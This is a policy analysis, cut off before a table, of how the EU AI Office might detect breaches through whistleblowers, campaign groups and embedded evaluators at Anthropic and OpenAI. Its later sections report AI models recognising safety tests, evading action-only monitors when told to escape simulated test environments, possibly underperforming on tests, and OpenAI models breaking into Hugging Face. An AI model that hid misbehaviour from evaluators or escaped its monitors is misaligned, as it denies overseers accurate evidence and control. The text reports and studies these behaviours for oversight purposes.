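*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at how whistleblowers in other fields behaved. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower support group. They recorded 58 details of each case from interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries.

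At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. Half first raised the problem internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside the organisation. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. The figures are ranges because the sources were unclear about some cases.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample has important limits. It contains only people who succeeded in exposing wrongdoing, mostly famous ones, so it cannot show how they differ from colleagues who stayed silent. Only 13% sought anonymity, but the true share is probably higher because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. The sample is also so small that, even if it were representative of all whistleblowers, 17 victims of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to just over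 70%.

Their ten recommendations fall into five areas:

- a reward of 10% to 30% of the penalty or more, with penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law;
- a ban on retaliation, and witness protection for people who receive threats of violence;
- anonymous reporting, with strong cybersecurity at the office that receives the reports;
- enough staff and money to process reports;
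- publicity, visible support from officials and industry, and advice for people who are unsure whether they have seen a breach.

The AI Office already offers anonymity and some advice, and the Directive bans retaliation in the cases it covers. It is harder to assess whether the Office has enough staff to handle reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2024 financial year, and critics say that the 30 to 50 people who sort them are far too few. At the same rate, the three people who receive reports at the AI Office could handle 1,500 to 2,500 a year. The Office supervises far fewer companies, so it may never receive that many, but one detailed report about a model evaluation could take a specialist weeks.

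A larger study measured how often employees expose wrongdoing compared with other groups. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had brought each one to light:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
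| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Analysts, investors who bet against the company and others account for the rest. The SEC and the auditors, whose job was to check, together exposed about as many frauds as employees did. This supports the idea that a small AI regulator should collect evidence from many sources.

We can learn little about AI companies from the exact shares. Accounting fraud eventually leaves money missing, and some investors can profit by finding it. A skipped safety test may never have visible consequences, and nobody outside the company makes money by discovering it. Employees would therefore probably account for a larger share of detected safety breaches than of detected frauds. They wouldn't necessarily expose more breaches than frauds, though, because only a handful of people at an AI company may know how a particular test ended. Like Beri and Baker's sample, the study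 leaves out wrongdoing that nobody exposed.

### Whether to pay whistleblowers

The AI Office pays whistleblowers no rewards. The best evidence for rewards comes from the same fraud study. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim part of the money the government recovers from a fraudulent company, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, such as the quality of its billing records, but the gap is large. Beri and Baker's cases add little evidence on rewards, because only four of the 30 people had used a legal process that could have paid them.

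Employees of AI companies have a lot to lose by reporting violations. Suppose an engineer who reports one has a 50% chance of losing their job, which would cost them €4 million in future pay, and a 25% chance that the report leads to a fine. The expected loss is €2 million, so if only money mattered, the reward for a report that leads to a fine would have to be at least €8 million. If the reward were 20% of the fine, the fine would have to be at least €40 million. The Commission could impose such a fine on a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

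Opponents of rewards argue that money may attract false or exaggerated reports, which a small office has to check. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm to compliance if officials rarely act on them. That is true for deterrence, but someone still has to read the reports. Opponents also argue that rewards might weaken moral motives, which at least 87% of the whistleblowers in the sample seemed to have. Beri and Baker report that experiments on this conflict, but conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

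Paying whistleblowers a share of fines could also delay warnings, which is a more serious problem for AI safety. An engineer who tells a manager about a shortened test may get it finished before release, but one who expects a share of a fine has a reason to say nothing until the company has released the model and broken the law. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by also paying people who first reported internally. Rewards tied to fines would also encourage people to report breaches that are easy to prove, such as a false date in a document, over dangers that are serious but legally uncertain.

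Britain's financial regulators advised against rewards in 2014. They found no evidence that the American payments had produced more or better reports, and noted that very few people received them. The health care figures suggest that payments do produce more or better reports, at least for fraud.

For the AI Office, extending whistleblower protection to more people looks more urgent than offering rewards. A reward would do little for an employee in California who fears dismissal now and might receive money in five years, if the Commission ever imposed a fine. The case for rewards will become stronger once the Commission imposes large fines regularly enough for employees to expect them.

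### Checking published documents

Outsiders can check a company's published documents without permission. The public summary of training content is the easiest to check. Euractiv looked at developers' summaries and found many brief or missing. Comparing a summary with the AI Office's template takes perhaps an hour, but it can't reveal a data source that the company has left out.

Several studies have scored company documents more systematically, mostly against standards other than the duties of model providers. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. These scores measure quality rather than compliance, since neither the AI Act nor California's law requires a company to meet all 65 criteria.

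*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used public information to check 16 companies against promises they had made to the US government. The average score was 53%, but only 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the company had published nothing to show that it kept the promise, so it may still have excellent security.

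*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) summarises two studies of the pages that describe models and datasets on Hugging Face. Kapitsaki examined 11,682 popular dataset pages and found that 3.47% described the source of the data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model pages and found that technical details were usually present but safety information was largely missing. Both studies judged pages against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so a page could fall short without its author breaking any duty of a model provider.

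### Alleged violations on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues then asked whether people on the platform mention the AI Act. They collected more than 4.2 million description pages, about a million discussions and tens of millions of change notes, all public and created up to 2 September 2026, one month after enforcement began. They searched these for the Act's names and number, and two people independently classified every match.

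They found 1,394 description pages that mention the Act, or about one in 3,000. Most state briefly that the model complies or that the user is responsible, and seldom explain how the developer meets the requirements. One developer claimed that a model was not general-purpose because its training had used fewer than 10^23 operations, and attributed this threshold to the Act, although it comes from the Commission's guidelines.

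Only 41 discussions mention the Act, and 15 of them allege a violation. One user opened ten of the 15, each warning of a possible risk. One warning cited Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. Other users reported this person for spam in three cases, and the owners hid two of the discussions. Four of the remaining five allegations concern licences and copyright, and the fifth concerns a model's ethics.

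This is weak evidence of public monitoring. The study counts only explicit mentions of the law in English, so it misses people who complain about a missing licence or training summary without naming the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did not verify the allegations, so the study can't show how many were correct. If the AI Office searched the platform for leads, two-thirds of the explicit allegations would come from one person.

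The licence complaints could be more useful, because the Act's open-source exemptions depend partly on the licence and anyone can see whether a model's page names one. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 37.8% of models on the platform declared a licence in a form that software can read. An automated search could therefore produce a long list of providers that may be wrong to rely on the exemptions, although most of their listed models would probably be too small or too narrow to count as general-purpose.

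### The Midas Project's case against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a US campaign group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, carried out a more detailed outside check. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

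GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI placed in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework prescribes safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Soon after OpenAI released the model, the Midas Project alleged that the company had done so without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

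The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

The group could make its case because OpenAI had published both the rule and a report on the model. It could show an apparent conflict between the two documents, but it could not inspect the internal tests or find out which safeguards were running. The case also depended on what OpenAI meant by its wording, and a company that writes its own rules can benefit if they are vague.

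The Midas Project has made similar charges against other companies. Its strongest example in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is xAI. Under its own framework, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test, but a week later it released one that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. This happened in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so xAI broke a promise at most.

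This method is less useful when a company's binding commitments are weak. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. An outsider who compared Anthropic's conduct with the binding framework would probably find no breach, because it requires so little.

Outsiders in Europe may have even less to compare, because signatories of the Code of Practice have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

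### How California responded

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. About a week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the office was "beefing up" its expertise through a new AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

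After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the Midas Project renewed its criticism. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). This strengthens the case that OpenAI needed the safeguards by July, but it proves little about whether it needed them in February, because GPT-5.3-Codex was a different, older model.

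California Attorney General Bonta then announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena sought more information about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

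In mid-November, California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

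The suit concerns cybersecurity incidents, and the state does not appear to have announced any finding on GPT-5.3-Codex, so it would be wrong to credit the Midas Project with the case. The group raised concerns about OpenAI's safeguards five months before the attack on Hugging Face, but the state's first publicly announced investigation of the company's cybersecurity came after the attack.

### Standing after a discovery

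The Midas Project could not have sued OpenAI under SB 53 itself. Only the Attorney General can enforce the duties of developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law gives private parties no right to sue over a breach, according to the National Law Review. Outsiders in the EU are in a similar position, while employees have somewhat stronger rights:

| Group | Breaches it is best placed to find | Standing under the AI Act |
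|---|---|---|
| Employees and contractors | Shortened tests, false records, unreported incidents, weak security | Protected if EU law governs the contract. The AI Office promises feedback but need not open a case. |
| Researchers | Missing training summaries, unsuitable licences, claims that tests of the released model contradict | No explicit right to complain about a model. They can send evidence to the AI Office. |
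| Campaign groups | Releases that conflict with a company's published promises | The same as researchers |

If the AI Office does not act on the engineer's log, the engineer may have to decide whether to go public. Under the Directive, public disclosure can be lawful if a national authority fails to respond in time. This is less certain if the AI Office fails to respond, because the Directive's deadlines are written for national authorities. To be safe, the engineer could also report to a national authority.

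Researchers and campaign groups can strengthen their position by working with someone who has a formal role. A downstream provider could attach a researcher's comparison of training summaries to its own complaint. A member of the Scientific Panel could use a researcher's or campaign group's evidence of a serious risk in a draft alert.

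## Independent evaluators and auditors

Researchers and campaign groups can examine only what a company publishes. Third-party evaluators can see more because a company or a regulator gives them access, but the terms of that access determine what they can find and whom they can tell. Suppose an evaluator visits the provider that stopped its cyberattack tests after 12 of 50 runs. The evaluator could discover the missing runs in minutes by reading the test log, but might never learn of them if given access only to the finished model.

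### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Testing a model means measuring what it can do, for example by giving it 50 programs to break into. Reviewing a company's safety practices means reading its risk assessments, and perhaps questioning its staff, to judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. Auditing compliance means checking the company's conduct against a written rule and stating whether it complied. Only an auditor would have to say whether the provider in the example met its duty to evaluate the model.

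Testing is the most established job of independent evaluators and auditors. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test abilities such as deceiving, planning laboratory work and carrying out cyberattacks.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, also reviews companies' safety practices. In May 2026 it examined Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research (METR, 2026). METR found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion, then published an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

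Some reviews are based on very little evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

A reviewer who reads internal documents can also check whether the company was candid in the public version. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

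None of this is auditing. METR wrote in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. The AI Act does not require model providers to undergo compliance audits, although Illinois will require them from 2028. The EU does require them of very large online platforms, under the Digital Services Act:

| | Testing a model | Reviewing safety practices | Auditing compliance |
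|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Outside tests of GPT-5 | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act |
| Who hires the evaluator | The developer | The developer | The platform, which must pay for the audit |
| Access | The model, sometimes before release | Internal reports, and staff or systems if the company agrees | All relevant data and premises |
| Who receives the result | The developer, and often the public | The developer and the public | The platform, which must send it to the Commission and publish it |
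| Who may edit it | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The platform may remove confidential material, but only from the public version |

### How the Commission appoints experts

When the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92, it can appoint independent experts to do the work. The company then neither chooses nor pays the evaluator, and the evaluator reports to the Commission. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, there are four ways to appoint experts:

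- The Commission can publish an open call with selection criteria.
- It can use such a call to build a standing list, then pick people from the list without another selection procedure.
- It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.
- It can buy the work through the EU's public procurement procedures.

A standing list could save a lot of time in an urgent case. The Commission took more than eight months to appoint the Scientific Panel after applications closed, and a developer could release several successors to a new model in that time.

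The Commission has to assess whether an expert is independent of every provider, including companies whose models are not under investigation. It must consider shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources, and any earlier evaluations the expert carried out for the Commission. It must also consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate information security.

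The 12-month look-back at contracts affects the organisations with the most experience. If the Commission wanted to evaluate an OpenAI model in March 2027, the rule would affect Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all reached agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Transluce is included because it has a contract, even though it receives no payment. All four would face the same difficulty with a Google model, because the rule covers contracts with any provider.

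These contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, since the regulation only requires the Commission to take them into account. The Commission could reasonably accept a tester who finished a short, unpaid project for another company ten months earlier, but would have much more reason to reject someone still working in the offices of the company under investigation. Marius Hobbhahn, for instance, could be appointed directly to the Panel, but officials would have to weigh Apollo Research's work at OpenAI because he co-founded Apollo.

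The provider can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations", but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This strict standard should stop companies from delaying an evaluation with weak complaints. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to protect confidential information.

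An accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts must tell the Commission if they take a job with that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation. The regulation contains no similar duty for the experts who evaluated the model. An evaluator could test a company's model while hoping for a job there, and accept one soon after.

The Commission also pays contractors to develop tests. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, with separate contracts for subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The contractors help officials prepare and run evaluations, but the Commission decides whether a company has broken the law.

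### What the Code asks of providers

Article 55 does not require providers to use outside evaluators. Under the Code of Practice, however, a company that has signed the safety chapter should have qualified third-party evaluators test the model for each systemic risk the company has identified, in addition to running its own tests.

A company may skip outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks the company has already assessed. The second is when the company searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company could exploit it by offering terms so unattractive that nobody applies. Officials could check for this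 by asking to see the call and any applications.

After release, signatories should give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They may normally delay publication of the findings for no more than 30 working days after learning of them, with exceptions if publication would increase the risk.

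The Code lets the provider choose its evaluator and covers tests rather than compliance audits. In the example, the provider could meet this part of the Code by having an outside team run a good cyberattack test, even though it had logged 12 runs and reported 50.

### METR's team at Anthropic

After the summer's hacking incidents, two companies promised evaluators much deeper access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared the team to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

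Anthropic announced the first team of independent evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications but can still require some redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

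METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions about risk but omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had redacted confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

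The public can't see the redacted evidence, so it has to trust METR's judgement. The AI Office doesn't, because the Commission can demand that evidence from the company. METR's table would help officials decide what to ask for, and an evaluator's notes on redactions could save a small office weeks of searching.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

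Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, and the loss of the veto answers part of the criticism. METR's earlier finding against the company's risk report also shows that METR is willing to disagree in public. But the comparison with bank supervision remains weak. A bank supervisor works for a public authority and the bank cannot refuse it access, whereas METR needs Anthropic's consent for access and cannot order the company to change anything.

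### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, are narrower. OpenAI chose four organisations and gave each its own subject:

| Assessor | Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with limits on conversations with employees |
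| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

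Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms of access. Transluce's staff can examine several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, read the models' unedited reasoning and study past test runs. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides on requests for further access and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and may say whether restrictions affected its conclusions, but it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

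Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. An unreleased model did much of the damage in the Hugging Face breach, so this restriction covers the kind of model that has caused the most concern. The complete report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Commission could also ask OpenAI for the complete report, although the company might argue that the AI Act does not apply to unreleased models.

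Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as explaining that OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. In the running example, if an engineer mentioned the shortened tests over lunch, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the log itself before publishing this.

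The agreements also give OpenAI time to respond before publication. In September, OpenAI had already listed time to fix findings among seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable if a report would show attackers how to bypass a safeguard. It is harder to justify if the report finds that the company broke a promise, because publishing that finding would not help attackers.

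Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

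By 4 December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), this might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo could raise the problem publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain its limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". If Apollo had lacked that right, readers might have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

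### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

When a company chooses its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to please it. The best test of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

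They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories for two years. A random draw placed 233 factories under new rules and left the other 240 under the old system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor. The new rules changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered proper measurements and a modest profit.
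- Engineers from independent technical colleges returned to a random sample of factories and repeated about a fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were largely false. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit.

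Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which had most to fear from the regulator.

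The experiment shows that honest reports can change companies' behaviour if a regulator may act on them. The researchers changed all the rules at once, so they could not measure how much each one contributed.

The new arrangements at AI companies share few of the features that worked in Gujarat:

| Feature | Gujarat's new rules | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Experts under Article 92 |
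|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Random draw | Anthropic | OpenAI | The Commission |
| Who pays | Central fund | METR has raised its own funding | Transluce works unpaid, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | The Commission |
| Does a second team repeat the work? | Yes, for a random sample | Not announced | Not announced | Possible, but not required |
| Does the regulator receive the full report? | Yes | Not automatically | Not automatically | Yes |

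Companies' power to choose their evaluators is probably a bigger problem than the fees they pay them. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's fees to survive. But it does need access, and an evaluator that upsets a company may not get it next time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work. These include rules on pay that depends on the result and on when evaluators should withdraw from a case, but they would not stop a company from choosing another evaluator.

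If five teams are qualified to test a model and one is lenient, a company that knows which one can choose it every time, while a random draw would select it 20% of the time. The Commission could choose its own experts at random, at least among those with the right specialism. It could also have a second team repeat part of each evaluation, such as 10 of 50 test runs.

Repeating the work is harder than in Gujarat because no simple instrument measures how safe a model is. Two honest teams can use different methods and reach different conclusions. But a second team can rerun the same test on the same version of the model and count the runs in a log.

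A theoretical model points in the same direction. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) assume that a company meets the visible requirements, then spends on real safety only to the extent that it fears someone will find evidence against it. In their worked example, the chance of harm starts at 60%. The company reduces it to 37% when there are no independent audits and customers can hardly switch suppliers. The chance falls to 27% if switching is easier, and to zero if strong audit rights are added as well.

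The figures are illustrative, and few real risks fall to zero. The useful part is the assumption that an audit is independent when the company cannot weaken it by restricting access. OpenAI's pilot only partly meets that condition, because OpenAI can refuse its assessors' requests for more access.

### Why a clean test result does not prove compliance

Even an independent test may miss dangerous behaviour if the model detects the test and behaves better than it does in ordinary use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a test in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a safety evaluation in 96% of cases. That alone doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result.

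Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, an evaluator who ran 1,000 tasks would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing the problem. If it suspected a test in 96% of the tasks, it would misbehave in only 0.04% of all tasks, and the evaluator would have a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Evaluators can look for signs of such suspicion in the reasoning that many models write out while they work through a problem. The institute found that this is becoming less reliable, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what it shows when asked to. When the institute told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. It concluded that other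 methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Evaluators inside a company can partly get around the problem of a model recognizing tests by studying records of its ordinary work, which it was less likely to treat as a test, and by comparing versions from different stages of training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.

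Those procedures also need testing. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. The reliability of a company's statement that its monitors detected no misbehaviour therefore depends on how well those monitors work.

Regulators also need to distinguish whether a model is safe from whether its provider complied with the law. A provider could honestly complete all 50 cyberattack runs and report a clean result for a dangerous model because the model recognised the test, while a provider that skipped 38 of the runs could be selling a harmless one. The AI Office needs the log to establish whether the provider did what it promised, and a good test to establish whether the model is dangerous.

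A test that finds a dangerous ability is usually stronger evidence than one that doesn't. In the earlier example of a Scientific Panel alert, a tester got the model to break into 30 programs, where its provider had reported 5, which showed that the model had the ability. If the tester had also got 5, the model might have been unable to break into more, or it might have performed below its ability in both tests.

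When models can recognise tests, it is also harder to say what Article 55 requires. Providers must use state-of-the-art methods, and a test that most advanced models recognise may soon fall short of that standard. Officials could ask each provider how often its model mentioned a possible test and what the provider did to correct for it. A provider that had never checked would struggle to show that its methods met the standard.

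### A shortage of evaluators

The same few organisations are involved in almost every arrangement. METR, for example, works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If 12 developers each wanted six evaluators in their offices all year, together they would need 72 people with rare skills, about as many as the AI Office's two main enforcement units employ. The Commission needs people with the same skills, preferably ones without recent contracts with providers.

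Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes. Evaluators also need good security, because they hold information that criminals and foreign governments may want. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but deeper access to companies will make evaluators more attractive targets.

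Large accounting and consulting firms could fill some of the gap, as Accenture has begun to do at Anthropic. They have experience with checklists, records and conflict-of-interest rules, so they may be well suited to checking whether a company ran the tests it reported, though they are less likely to invent a new test for deception. Dividing the work this way would free the few specialists for questions only they can answer.

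Private evaluators may, however, weaken public ones. They recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the AI Office. If the best specialists and most useful knowledge end up in private organisations, governments may come to depend on those organisations. Politicians may also decide that a company with evaluators in its offices needs less supervision. Gyges goes further, arguing that the comparison with bank supervision looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

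Supporters can reply that public bodies do not yet have enough specialists for this work, and that nobody would be safer if the companies had no outside evaluators in the meantime. Private teams can also develop methods and train people for governments. METR has offered to help governments and other auditors run tests that it designs. Transluce says embedded assessments cannot replace public oversight.

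Evaluators who publish a company's redactions and refusals give officials leads they could not have found themselves. Those who report only to the company add little to the AI Office's knowledge. The Commission could also charge providers a fee and use it to pay evaluators it selects. It already charges very large online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, but lawmakers would probably have to create a similar power for AI models.

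The Office would still need its own specialists if it hired evaluators. Its staff would have to write the questions, notice when an evaluator has tested the wrong thing, and defend the conclusion in court if the company appeals. If they could not judge the evaluators' work, the Office would depend on the evaluators instead of on the companies.

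## How other laws and proposals divide the work

Since 2023 the Commission has also supervised the largest online platforms, under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires these companies to undergo yearly audits and pay for their supervision, while the AI Act doesn't require model providers to do either. Three US states rely mainly on companies' published safety commitments and leave the courts to punish breaches. Some American proposals would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies or license private firms to regulate them.

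### Central supervision of the largest platforms

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Only the Commission enforces these rules. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise smaller platforms.

A company on the Commission's list must assess the risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal products, and reduce them. An independent auditor checks whether it has complied each year. Under the Council of the EU's text of the law, the company must send the audit report to the Commission without undue delay. It must publish the report, its risk assessment and its response to the auditor within three months. It must also employ compliance officers who work independently of the rest of the business and can warn the board directly.

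The DSA also gives researchers a right to data. A researcher applies to the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base. If the coordinator grants the status of *vetted researcher*, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. Researchers don't need this status for data that is already public on the platform. Under the AI Act, a researcher needs a model provider's consent to read its test logs, unless the Commission has appointed the researcher as an expert.

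If the AI Act had similar rules, an auditor could discover the runs that the provider left out when it cut its cyberattack tests short. But the provider would choose and pay the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid theirs under the system that produced false reports.

### What opened the main cases, and how long they took

The Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings under the DSA by the end of 2025. It has since published the dates of its main steps in the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, whose title abbreviates very large online platforms and search engines. The table combines those dates with the latest findings against Meta:

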